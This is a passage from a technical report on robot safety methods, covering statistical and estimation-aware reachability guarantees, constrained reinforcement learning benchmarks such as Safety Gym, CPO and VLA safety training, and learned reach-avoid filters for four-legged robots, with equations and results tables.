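A guarantee of this type is much weaker than a proof for all states. If a filter checks 100 states a second and 0.1% of them violate the condition, it meets a violation every ten seconds on average. The real rate could be much higher or lower, because a moving robot doesn't visit states in the same proportions as the tester sampled them. Lin and Bansal partly avoid this problem by simulating a whole run from each sampled state, so their percentage is the share of starting states from which the robot later fails. Hsu and colleagues warn that the most dangerous events are often rare because they are extreme, so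 a statistical assessment misses them. They consider such guarantees suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner but not for a self-driving car.

The samples must also be fresh, because retesting a repaired network on the states where it failed shows nothing about the other states. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) compute safe sets directly from recorded transitions, and their theorem requires independently collected datasets for the steps of the computation. They regard updating a robot's filter from one growing, reused dataset as a practical procedure without this guarantee.

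Finally, the bound no longer holds when conditions change. If the quadrotor's designers had tested 13,809 states before someone switched on the fan, the result would not have applied to the flight afterward.

### When the robot doesn't know its own state

Motion-capture cameras measured the quadrotor's position, and Wabersich and colleagues explicitly assume that the state can be measured directly. Most robots have to estimate their state from noisy sensors. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) extended reachability to this case.

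Their method works on the robot's belief, which consists of the estimated state and its covariance $\Sigma$, a matrix that describes how uncertain the estimate is. An estimator such as a Kalman filter predicts the next measurement and corrects the estimate by the difference. The reachability game treats this difference as one more opponent, which may take the worst value up to $\kappa$ standard deviations. The method also enlarges the failure set by

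$$\kappa\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_{pp})},$$

which is $\kappa$ times the standard deviation of the position error in its most uncertain direction. For motion in a plane with Gaussian errors, a positive value then means that the robot is outside the true failure set at that instant with a probability of at least $1 - e^{-\kappa^2/2}$, or 98.9% for $\kappa = 3$.

Paudel and Borquez compared several filters in simulation. The pursuit game is the one from the aircraft section, but with different speeds and turn rates. Its column shows the runs that began with the least uncertainty. The car uses a beacon to measure its position, and its position estimate becomes less certain as it drives away.

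| Filter ($\kappa = 3$) | Collisions: pursuit game | Planar quadrotor | Car with beacon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | 100% | 93.4% |
| Reachability, ignoring the error | 30.4% | 70.8% | 61.3% |
| Reachability with the largest fixed margin | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Barrier function on the belief | 7.7% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Estimation-aware reachability | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |

Ignoring the error made the filter almost useless in the pursuit game. A large fixed margin worked as well as the new method in two of the three simulations, but it intervened in 49% of the car's time steps, compared with 29% for the new method. Each result of zero collisions comes from 2,000 runs, so by the formula above, we can be 95% confident that the collision rate is below 0.15%.

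The 2.5% in the pursuit game can exceed the 1.1% expected from the theorem because the theorem covers single instants, and a five-second run has many of them. The value function also had a horizon of only one second. At this level of uncertainty, a comparison with a grid showed that the neural network approximating the value function marked 8.5% of the unsafe region as safe.

Caution restricts the robot here too. In the pursuit game, the unsafe region was on average 14 to 37 times as large as with perfect sensing, and the filter intervened in at least 91% of runs. Paudel and Borquez chose unusually noisy sensors to make the effect visible, so a robot with better sensors would be less restricted. The guarantee also requires the estimator's uncertainty to be calculated correctly. If a sensor drifts and the covariance doesn't reflect it, the margin will be too small.

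## Robots trained under a cost limit: constrained reinforcement learning

A filter corrects a task policy's mistakes one command at a time, while constrained reinforcement learning tries to train a policy that makes fewer mistakes. In November 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks for comparing constrained reinforcement learning methods. The neural networks in the first Safety Gym experiments had two layers of 256 units, but researchers now train VLA models with much the same methods.

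*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) describes the tasks, which use three robots: Point, which slides around on a plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each has to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box, while avoiding danger zones, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so a robot can't memorize a route. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step in which the robot does something unsafe adds one unit of cost.

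### Reward and cost

In reinforcement learning, a robot tries actions and receives a reward after each one. Its policy, usually a neural network with weights $\theta$, gives a probability for each action. The algorithm changes the policy to make actions with good results more likely, with the goal of maximizing the expected total reward per episode.

The simplest way to add safety is to subtract a fixed penalty from the robot's reward each time it has an accident. But designers have to choose the penalty in advance, and they can't calculate what accident rate it will lead to. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns to accept accidents, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the trips pay well enough, the car makes more money by driving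 recklessly and paying the fines.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps reward and cost apart. The designer chooses an acceptable cost $d$, and the algorithm looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d,$$

where $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and the cost at step $t$. The Safety Gym experiments used $d = 25$. Ray and colleagues argue that a separate cost is also easier to reuse, because a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building.

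### A penalty that adjusts itself

Lagrangian methods turn the limit into a penalty whose weight $\lambda$ changes during training. They start from the function

$$L(\theta, \lambda) = J_r(\theta) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\theta) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

We can think of $\lambda$ as chosen by an opponent who wants to make $L$ as small as possible. If the cost is above the limit, the opponent can make $L$ arbitrarily low by raising $\lambda$. If the cost is below the limit, the opponent's best choice is $\lambda = 0$, which leaves just the reward. The policy that does best against this opponent therefore solves the constrained problem.

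In practice, the algorithm changes $\theta$ and $\lambda$ a little at a time. It moves $\theta$ in the direction that raises $L$ and $\lambda$ in the direction that lowers it:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The penalty weight rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls while it is below.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route, with a reward of 20 and a cost of 60, or a detour, with a reward of 14 and a cost of 10. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of cost, the short route scores $20 - 60\lambda$ and the detour scores $14 - 10\lambda$, so the short route is better when $\lambda$ is below 0.12 and the detour is better when $\lambda$ is above 0.12. If the average cost is limited to 25, the best policy takes the short route in 30% of episodes, for an average cost of 25 and an average reward of 15.8.

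The algorithm may never settle on that policy. If the robot fully adapts to each new value of $\lambda$, it switches back and forth, taking the short route after about three of every ten updates and the detour after the rest. The cost averages 25 over training, but each policy has a cost of either 60 or 10. Real policies change more gradually, which makes the swings smaller. Even so, Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, list oscillation among the well-known weaknesses of Lagrangian methods.

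### A limit on every update

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted the policy to stay close to the limit throughout training. Their method, CPO, works out a new penalty at every update. It estimates how the reward and the cost would respond to a small change $\Delta$ in the network's weights and then solves

$$\max_{\Delta}\; g^\top \Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\theta_k) + b^\top \Delta \le d, \qquad \tfrac12\, \Delta^\top H \Delta \le \delta,$$

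where $\theta_k$ are the current weights, and $g$ and $b$ are the slopes of the reward and the cost. The last condition keeps the step inside a trust region, in which the slopes should still be roughly right. Its left side approximates the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently the old and new policies act. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how much the expected returns of two policies can differ, given the average divergence between them.

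Suppose the current policy has a cost of 22, and the step that most increases the reward would raise the cost by 6. CPO searches the trust region for another step that raises the predicted cost by no more than 3.

The prediction may be wrong, though. *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024) explains that CPO uses linear approximations of the reward and cost and a second-order approximation of the divergence. If the true cost curves upward, the new policy could have a cost of 27 instead of the predicted 25. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) write in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* that the exact update takes too much computation, so practical versions of CPO can exceed the limit during training.

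### What the benchmark found

Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on 18 Safety Gym environments, with three runs each. PPO and TRPO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms that ignore the cost. The table gives averages as percentages of PPO's results:

| Algorithm | Reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO | 109% | 113% | 100% |
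| CPO | 78% | 59% | 65% |
| PPO with Lagrangian penalty | 24% | 3% | 25% |
| TRPO with Lagrangian penalty | 33% | 2% | 27% |

The Lagrangian versions came close to meeting the cost limit but lost most of the reward. CPO kept more of the reward but mostly failed to meet the limit, which contradicted the 2017 paper. Ray and colleagues attribute this to CPO's approximation errors, which they think mattered more in these harder environments. However, they left out a learned failure predictor used in the original CPO experiments and tuned all the algorithms by hand, so the ranking is not conclusive about CPO.

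Doggo had the worst results. It learned to walk and reach goals when trained without a cost limit. With a limit, its reward was zero under PPO with a Lagrangian penalty, and under TRPO with the same kind of penalty it was 5% of what PPO earned without one. A robot that makes little progress toward its goals can easily meet a cost limit, so a low cost means little unless the reward is also known.

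Later work produced simpler algorithms and broader benchmarks. In *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) compute the ideal new policy without regard to the network that will represent it, then fit the network to that policy. They report better results on simulated walking tasks. *GUARD* (2023) builds on Safety Gym to compare more algorithms on one platform. Safety-Gymnasium, also from 2023, is the successor to Safety Gym. According to Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, it has more varied tasks, better simulation and support for current training software, and keeps the original aim of testing safety during training.

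### What a limit of 25 permits

A robot meets a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode on average if it has 25 in every episode, or if it has 250 in one episode out of ten and none in the other nine. The delivery robot's best policy takes the dangerous route in 30% of episodes, because taking it less often would leave part of the allowed cost unused.

Designers can limit the conditional value at risk instead of the average cost. This is the average over a chosen share of episodes, those with the highest costs. For the worst 10%, it is 25 for the first robot and 250 for the second. Designers can also use a chance constraint, which limits the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a set amount.

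In principle, a very low limit on the average cost also works. Every episode with an accident costs at least 1, so the probability of an accident in an episode can't be higher than the expected cost. A limit of 0.01 therefore means that at most 1% of episodes contain an accident. Mestres and colleagues cite a version of this argument for costs that count less the later they occur. But the algorithm then has almost no accidents to learn from. In the Safety Gym experiments, each update for Point and Car used 30 episodes. If 1% of episodes contain an accident, about three quarters of such batches contain none.

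The stricter answer is a constraint on every step. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this form in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. With positive margins meaning safe, it is

$$l_i(x_t) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every step } t \text{ and every constraint } i.$$

When the constraint applies at every step, an accident in one episode can't be offset by caution in another. But a robot can satisfy the constraint at the current step even when a crash is already certain, like the cart that was too close to the wall to stop. The algorithm therefore has to look ahead, so it must know the dynamics or learn something equivalent.

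Magliano and colleagues assume that the dynamics and constraints are known. Their safety layer scales down only the part of an action that leads toward a constraint. An earlier version also scaled down movements away from it, so a robot near the constraint had trouble moving away, which slowed learning. In simulation, training with the new version was much faster and sometimes led to better final performance.

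### Accidents during training

A robot in Safety Gym that keeps its average cost at the limit throughout a training run of 10 million steps still takes 250,000 unsafe steps. That is fine in a simulator, but not on a physical robot that can break or hurt someone. Ray and colleagues note that algorithms that learn only from their latest experience have to keep having accidents to learn about them.

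*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* presents an algorithm that, with high probability, keeps the expected cost under the limit in every training episode. The algorithm draws many plausible versions of the dynamics from a learned model and uses only policies whose predicted cost stays under a tightened limit in all of them. With enough samples, at least one is probably close to the true dynamics. The method needs an initial policy that is safe under every plausible version, and its proof relies on the RKHS norm bound that engineers find hard to justify.

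Mestres and colleagues treat training itself as a control problem. They choose the direction $\xi$ in which to change the network's weights as close as possible to the best direction for the reward, subject to

$$\alpha\,\big(J_c(\theta) - d\big) + \nabla J_c(\theta)^\top \xi + \frac{\beta}{2}\lVert \xi \rVert^2 \le 0,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive. Apart from the last term, this is the control barrier condition with $h = d - J_c$ and the network's weights as the state. The cost may rise quickly while it is far below the limit and only slowly near it, and the last term leaves room for estimation and approximation errors. With enough episodes per update, a safe policy leads to another safe policy with any probability the designer chooses. "Safe" here still means that the average cost is within the limit.

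In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) argue that cost budgets suit only failures that a designer can occasionally tolerate. For walking robots, they hand control to a separate recovery controller whenever the robot strays too far from its normal posture. Only the steps in which the learning policy was in control count toward its update, because otherwise the algorithm would attribute the recovery controller's actions to the policy. On three simulated robots, the learning policy had 255, 43 and 21 times fewer falls in training than standard PPO, and its final reward was at least as high. These results depend on already having a good recovery controller.

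### Does a filter hold learning back?

Hsu and colleagues showed that, in principle, the best task policy performs just as well under an ideal filter. Oh and colleagues prove that a robot can also learn such a policy with the filter running, so the filter does not reduce performance in the long run, although many researchers assume it does. A filter can still slow learning, as it did for the quadrotor in the previous section.

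Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest safe set, and let $A_{\text{safe}}(x)$ contain the actions that are certain to keep the robot inside it from state $x$. A perfect filter $\phi$ satisfies two conditions:

$$\phi(x,a) \in A_{\text{safe}}(x) \;\text{ for every action } a, \qquad \phi(x,a) = a \;\text{ whenever } a \in A_{\text{safe}}(x).$$

During training, the algorithm treats the filter as part of the robot's environment. The filter replaces every unsafe action and leaves safe actions alone, so the robot's possible behaviors are exactly those of the policies that never fail. The best policy in this environment, run with the same filter, therefore earns as much reward as the best policy that is safe without a filter.

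The proof assumes that every episode starts in the safe set, that the dynamics and the filter don't change, and that rewards are bounded. It also assumes that the reinforcement learning algorithm converges on ordinary problems, but convergence is far from guaranteed with large neural networks. The theorem doesn't cover how long convergence takes.

The hardest assumption to meet is that the filter is perfect. A cart's filter might assume that the brakes can slow the cart at 1 m/s² when they can actually slow it at 2 m/s². At 2 m from the wall, the filter would then limit the cart to 2 m/s, although 2.8 m/s would be safe, and training could not raise that limit.

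Oh and colleagues tested the idea with the Car robot in Safety-Gymnasium. In one task, the robot drove to a goal among four pillars. In the other, it followed a circle as fast as possible inside a square wall. They used two filters, both based on a learned fallback policy and value function. One filter checked only the learned value. The other simulated each proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the robot stopped safely.

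The simulating filter had no violations in five runs of either task. The value filter had some, but fewer than CPO or a standard algorithm that ended the episode after each violation. Final rewards with either filter matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods, though CPO caught up on the first task only after much longer training. On the circle task, training with the simulating filter was the fastest and gave the highest reward, probably because the car spent less time exploring actions that led to crashes.

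These results show that filtering does not have to reduce performance. They are weaker evidence about real robots, because the walls and pillars stayed in the same place, the car could always stop, and the better filter could simulate the future at every step. The violation counts also cover only the training of the task policy, not the earlier training of the filter. In practice, the results support training the task policy with the filter it will later run with.

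### SafeVLA: a cost limit for instruction-following robots

SafeVLA (Borong Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the Lagrangian method to VLA models. It starts with a model that can already follow instructions and trains it further with PPO and an adjustable penalty weight. The test tasks, Safety-CHORES, simulate the Stretch, a wheeled robot with an arm, in household rooms. The robot gets images from two cameras and chooses among 20 actions to reach a place or fetch an object. The hazards include corners, blind spots, fragile objects and dangerous equipment.

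Tayal and Nambi compared SafeVLA with the same kind of model trained without a cost limit. In the navigation task, SafeVLA reduced the average cost per episode from 13.2 to 1.82, and the share of episodes in which the robot reached its goal without any violation rose from 45% to 59%. In the fetching task, the cost fell only from 14.1 to 8.98, and the share of successful episodes without a violation rose from 15% to 34%. Tayal and Nambi found a large improvement from SafeVLA even though they were testing a competing method. But a trained policy can still be far from safe, since about two thirds of SafeVLA's fetching episodes ended in failure or included a violation.

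### ShieldVLA: a penalty only where there is danger

A Lagrangian penalty influences every update, even when the robot is far from any hazard. Tayal and Nambi argue that this makes the policy too cautious. ShieldVLA instead trains a safety critic, a network that estimates the lowest safety margin still to come after a given action. The critic is a learned version of the safety value function, and the next section explains the equation behind it. Training uses only the reward where the critic's value is above a threshold, and where it is below, only shifts the action to raise that value.

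The critic learns from a margin for each camera image, but the images are unlabeled. A vision-language model rates each image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has to maneuver. A simple regression converts the weighted ratings into a margin. The regression needs only one label per episode, indicating whether anything unsafe happened.

All five test environments were simulated:

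| Task | Cost, SafeVLA | Cost, ShieldVLA | Safe success, SafeVLA | Safe success, ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car among obstacles | 2.66 | 1.30 | 22% | 32% |
| Small wheeled robot indoors | 14.6 | 6.90 | 34% | 54% |
| Safety-CHORES navigation | 1.82 | 1.44 | 59% | 68% |
| Safety-CHORES fetching | 8.98 | 5.50 | 34% | 49% |
| Arm reaching past an obstacle | 13.4 | 3.50 | 34% | 45% |

Tayal and Nambi report that ShieldVLA's cost was 57% lower on average, but the five reductions in their results average about 47%, ranging from 21% for navigation to 74% for the arm.

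Tayal and Nambi also tested the critic without the switching, using it as an ordinary penalty in every update for the wheeled robot. The cost was 7.8, about half of SafeVLA's, but safe success stayed at 33%. Switching between reward and safety reduced the cost only slightly further, to 6.9, but raised safe success to 54%. So the critic seems to account for most of the added safety, and the switching mainly helps the robot finish its task.

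ShieldVLA also had a lower cost than SafeVLA under unfamiliar colors and lighting. With both changed, the wheeled robot's cost rose from 14.6 to 22.7 under SafeVLA and from 6.9 to 10.7 under ShieldVLA. The critic is used only in training, so nothing checks the robot's actions while it is operating.

### SafeDojo: accidents in a predicted world

*SafeDojo* (2026) avoids further accidents during policy training by using a world model, a learned model that predicts what the robot's camera will show after a given action. The world model and a safety predictor learn from 1,500 recorded simulation runs for each group of tasks, half of them with collisions. For each instruction, the policy proposes 16 trajectories, and the world model predicts the camera images that each would produce. One network scores these images for task success, and the safety predictor estimates the probability of contact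 with an obstacle at each step. A trajectory's cost is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities.

The algorithm compares the trajectories with one another. Trajectory $i$, with reward $r_i$ and cost $c_i$, gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r} - \lambda\,\frac{c_i - \bar c}{\sigma_c},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\bar c$ are the averages over the 16 trajectories and $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_c$ the standard deviations. Training makes the actions in high-scoring trajectories more likely. The penalty weight follows the usual Lagrangian rule, with a limit of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05.

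This limit is also generous. If three of the 16 trajectories are certain to have long collisions and the other 13 have no risk, the average cost is 0.19, which meets the limit.

The penalty weight $\lambda$ also has little time to adjust. When the average cost is 0.1 above the limit, an update changes $\lambda$ by only 0.005, and training lasts 20 to 100 updates. The results therefore depend heavily on the starting value, although an adjustable penalty was meant to spare designers from choosing a weight by hand. On one task, the robot succeeded without a collision in 38% of runs with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6.

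The main tests used SafeLIBERO, a version of the LIBERO simulated robot-arm tasks with added obstacles. When the obstacles were near the target object, as in training, SafeDojo averaged 53.3% safe success, compared with 45.0% for SafeVLA and 39.0% for the same model trained only on collision-free demonstrations. When the obstacles were farther away along the path, a setup none of the methods had trained on, SafeDojo and SafeVLA were nearly tied at 49.6% and 49.5%.

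The gain disappeared for tasks with many steps. In the first setting, SafeDojo reached 34% on these tasks, the same as the model trained only on demonstrations, and SafeVLA reached 31%. *SafeDojo* notes that errors in the predicted images can build up over long tasks. On a real Franka arm, SafeDojo had the highest average safe success rate of the methods compared, 70% over five tasks, though there were few trials.

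On one task, the final policy had a predicted cost of 0.101, below the limit of 0.2. *SafeDojo* acknowledges that this does not show the robot stays within the original cost limit in deployment.

### Planning around hazards

The best argument for training is that the robot can plan around hazards, for example by picking up a cup from the side away from a vase. Avoiding collisions can also help the robot complete its task. In SafeDojo, removing the safety constraint on one task lowered success from 60% to 40% even with collisions allowed, because collisions blocked the arm, loosened its grip or knocked the target away. Adding a filter after training can instead lower success. In the same SafeLIBERO tests, one collision filter, described in a later section, reduced average safe success from 39.0% to 28.5%.

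But a policy that meets a limit on its average cost may still drive the arm into a glass, and nothing in the method will stop it. *VLSA* (2025) criticizes SafeVLA because the robot's safety at run time depends entirely on a probabilistic model's output. More training can make bad actions rarer, but to prevent harm that must never happen, the robot needs something that checks each action before the motors receive it.

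The theorem of Oh and colleagues suggests training a VLA model with its safety filter already in place. This requires a filter that works from camera images and leaves the robot enough freedom of action to complete its task. SafeVLA, ShieldVLA and SafeDojo all run without such a filter.

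## A four-legged robot running among obstacles: learned reachability

The state of a four-legged robot with 12 joints has about 36 numbers, far too many for a reachability grid, and nobody has a formula for the states from which it can still avoid a fall. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a robot can instead learn the safety value function by trial and error, using algorithms that normally learn to collect rewards. ShieldVLA's safety critic is also based on their equation for learning this function.

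### The lowest margin instead of the sum

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the reward now plus the value of the next state, so good steps can make up for bad ones. The safety value function takes a minimum instead, as in the aircraft game. Without an opponent, and with $s'$ for the state that follows action $a$, its equation is

$$V(s) = \min\big\{\, l(s),\; \max_a V(s') \,\big\}.$$

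One crash settles the value, however many safe steps surround it, and nobody has to decide how many points a crash should cost.

A learning algorithm can't rely on this equation. If a robot stands still with a margin of 0.5 m, its next state is the same as its current one, so the equation becomes $V = \min\{0.5, V\}$, which holds for every value of $V$ up to 0.5. An algorithm that starts with a guess of −10 will never correct it.

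Fisac and colleagues added a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\, l(s) + \gamma \min\big\{\, l(s),\; \max_a V(s') \,\big\}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first update for the standing robot gives $0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times (-10) = -8.95$. The error shrinks from 10.5 to 9.45, and by another 10% with each further update. Errors shrink in general because taking a minimum or maximum never widens the largest gap between two guesses, and multiplying by $\gamma$ narrows it. Such an update, called a contraction, has exactly one solution, and repeated updates approach it from any starting guess.

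Here is a small example with $\gamma = 0.9$, for a robot running toward a wall:

| State | Margin now | Possible next states | Discounted value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed | −1 | the same | −1 | −1 |
| Too late to stop | 1 | crashed | $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-1) = -0.8$ | −1 |
| Standing near the wall | 0.5 | the same | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Still able to stop | 2 | standing, or too late | $0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.65$ | 0.5 |

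Discounting gives the present margin extra weight, which makes the values a little too high and can hide a distant danger. Suppose the margin stays at 1 until an unavoidable crash $n$ steps later, where it drops to −1. The discounted value is then $1 - 2\gamma^n$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it is already positive when the crash is seven steps away, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ when it is 69 steps away. Researchers therefore usually raise $\gamma$ gradually toward 1 during training. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes the discount as ad hoc, and researchers are still looking for versions that converge without moving the boundary between safe and unsafe.

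When the robot also has a goal to reach, the discount errs in the other direction. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, interpret $\gamma$ as the probability that an episode continues. The robot has to reach a target without failing first, so an episode that ends before it gets there counts as a failure. They prove that the robot can therefore reach the target safely from any state classified as good by the discounted value.

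That proof covers exact solutions, but a neural network only approximates them. The networks that Hsu and colleagues trained sometimes predicted that the robot would reach its target safely when the network's own learned policy then failed. The rate of these false successes was 7 to 8% for a simple car, 20% for a simulated lunar lander and 23% for a chase between two cars.

### A fast policy and a recovery policy

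*Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a learned reach-avoid value to let a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kg, run among obstacles at up to 3.1 m/s. Earlier systems that avoided obstacles mostly stayed below 1 m/s.

The task policy is a neural network that takes in joint readings, the position of the goal and the distances to obstacles along 11 rays in front of the robot, and outputs target positions for the 12 joints. He and colleagues trained it in simulation, with 1,280 environments running in parallel and up to eight cylinders in the robot's way. It earned rewards for reaching the goal fast and lost 100 points for a collision. To prepare it for the real world, they varied the friction and the robot's weight, disturbed the motor torques at random and sometimes replaced ray distances with false ones. Without the torque disturbances in training, the real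 robot hit its head on the ground while running.

They then recorded 200,000 simulated runs of the finished policy and trained a second network to predict how such runs end. In this report's sign convention, its equation is

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\min\{l(s), g(s)\} + \gamma \min\big\{\, l(s),\; \max\{g(s), V(s')\} \,\big\},$$

where $g(s)$ is positive once the robot is within half a meter of its goal. There is no maximum over actions, because $s'$ is simply the state to which the fast policy leads. The network therefore estimates whether *this* policy will arrive without a collision, which is easier to learn than what the best possible policy could do. He and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.999999.

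At first, the margin $l$ was 1 when there was no collision and −1 when there was one. With this sudden jump, the network failed to detect danger at the sides of obstacles. To smooth the jump, He and colleagues relabeled the last ten steps before each collision so that the margin fell evenly from 0.8 to −1. This cut the full system's collision rate in simulation from 14.7% to 5.7%.

While the value is above 0.05, the fast policy controls the robot. Otherwise the system searches for combinations of forward, sideways and turning speed that would bring the value back above 0.05, and picks the one that takes the robot closest to the goal. A third network, the recovery policy, moves the legs to match those speeds. Its training included episodes that started at up to 5.5 m/s, and it may put the robot's knees on the ground to brake.

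For the main simulated test, He and colleagues packed eight obstacles into an area of 5.5 by 4 m. They compared the system with its fast policy alone and with a policy trained under a Lagrangian cost limit, using 10,000 runs for each trained policy:

| Controller | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Average speed when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
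| Lagrangian policy | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |
| Fast policy with recovery | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |

The recovery policy barely changed how often the robot arrived. It mostly caused the robot to get stuck among the obstacles instead of hitting them, which is preferable for a robot that weighs 12 kg and moves at 2 m/s. Adding the same value network and recovery policy to the Lagrangian policy lowered its collision rate to 2.8%, so training for safety and checking at run time worked better together than either did alone.

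On the real robot, the system reached the goal in 9 or 10 of 10 runs at each of three sites: a dim corridor, a playground and a hall with furniture. In other runs it dodged a stroller and walking people. Ten runs without a collision are weak evidence of safety, because they rule out only collision rates above about 26% with 95% confidence.

A perception error, not the value function, caused the one collision in the corridor. A separate network estimates the 11 distances from a depth camera, and it missed an object in the poor light.

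The switch also gives a weaker assurance than the filters in earlier sections. If the value were exact and the surroundings never changed, a run that began with a positive value would never need the recovery policy, because the fast policy would be safe all the way to the goal. The recovery policy is needed when an obstacle moves or comes into view, or when the estimate was wrong. In those cases, nothing checks that it can slow the robot in time, and the search for a new speed assumes the robot will quickly match it. He and colleagues also trained the value on obstacles that stand still, and they warn that the robot may not escape an object that moves faster than the recovery policy can move the robot.

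### A fallback that trains against an opponent

Random disturbances in a simulator rarely include the worst one, such as a sideways pull just as the robot lifts the wrong foot. *ISAACS* (2022) introduced a method that trains the fallback policy to prevent failures that a second network learns to cause. In *Gameplay Filters* (2024), Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues extended the method to reach-avoid games and built a safety filter for two four-legged robots, the Ghost Robotics S40 and the Unitree Go2.

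In the simulator, the opponent could pull on the robot's body with a force of 50 N, about the weight of a 5 kg object. The robot lost if anything except its feet touched the ground, and it won by reaching a stable stance. The value equation is the two-player reach-avoid equation, so it contains a maximum over the robot's commands and a minimum over the opponent's pulls.

The stance was important because policies that had learned only to avoid falling overreacted on the real robot and flipped it over. On the S40, the policy trained against the opponent withstood pulls of 100 to 150 N, depending on the direction, compared with 43 to 72 N for a policy trained with random disturbances.

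While the robot walks, the filter runs a short simulation before it accepts a command from the task policy. The simulated robot carries out the command and then follows the fallback policy, while the learned opponent attacks throughout. If the simulated robot reaches a stable stance without falling, the filter lets the task policy continue. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over. One simulation is enough, provided the opponent's attack really is the worst possible, because a fallback that withstands the worst attack also withstands all the others.

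This is a backup maneuver of the kind that protected the F-16, with a learned maneuver and a learned worst case. It also avoids relying on the value network's number. The comparison in the second row below intervened whenever that number fell under a threshold:

| S40 robot | Runs without a fall, tugged | Runs without a fall, uneven ground | Average time to goal, uneven ground |
|---|---|---|---|
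| Task policy alone | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 16 s |
| Filter using the learned value | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 34 s |
| Gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 41 s |

The last row is encouraging because the training had not included uneven ground, although the robot took two and a half times as long as without a filter. The weakest tug that brought down the S40 with the gameplay filter peaked at 52.7 N, just above the limit used in training. With the filter, the Go2 stayed upright in all five runs with tugs within the limit and in 8 of 10 overall. But with the manufacturer's walking controller, it also stayed upright in all five and in 7 of 10 overall, so the Go2 results don't show much of an advantage for the filter. People pulled the robots by hand, and Nguyen and colleagues caution that the conditions were never identical.

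### Where the estimates fail

Without a grid or a formula, the safety value and the worst-case opponent are both estimates. To test their estimates, Nguyen and colleagues trained a new opponent to defeat the finished filter and ran 1,000 simulated games. The robot stayed safe in 3% of them, compared with 84% when the same filter faced random disturbances.

The opponent inside the filter was therefore far from the worst one, and the filter approved commands that a better opponent could exploit. A designer who had tested only with random disturbances would have missed this almost completely. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that their filter is "not a method that should be placed in sole charge" of a system where a failure would be catastrophic. Later work has tried to improve the training. *MAGICS* (2024) updates the two players differently, and on a Go2 its policy withstood a pull that peaked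 above 120 N in a 25-second test.

Better training doesn't help with conditions the simulator leaves out. A robot trained on dry, firm ground may misjudge how quickly it can stop on wet leaves, and its value network will still output a value without indicating that it may be wrong. Statistical verification won't catch this error either if the test states come from the same simulator.

A filter can also fall short if its target doesn't cover what happens after the robot arrives. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) tested filters on a Go2 jumping across a 25 cm gap. A filter that only avoided failure rarely let the robot complete the jump. A reach-avoid filter often got it to the far side, but the robot could then fall on landing, because the task counted as done once it arrived. The proposed filter also requires the robot to stay safe afterward, and it succeeded significantly more often in simulation.

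### Humanoids: seeing a fall earlier

The discounted equation also learns slowly. Each update looks one step ahead, so news of a fall 100 steps later has to travel back through 100 states, and errors in the network can distort it on the way. In June 2026, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, proposed learning from longer stretches of a run. For each state, their algorithm draws a random number of steps $n$ and trains the network toward

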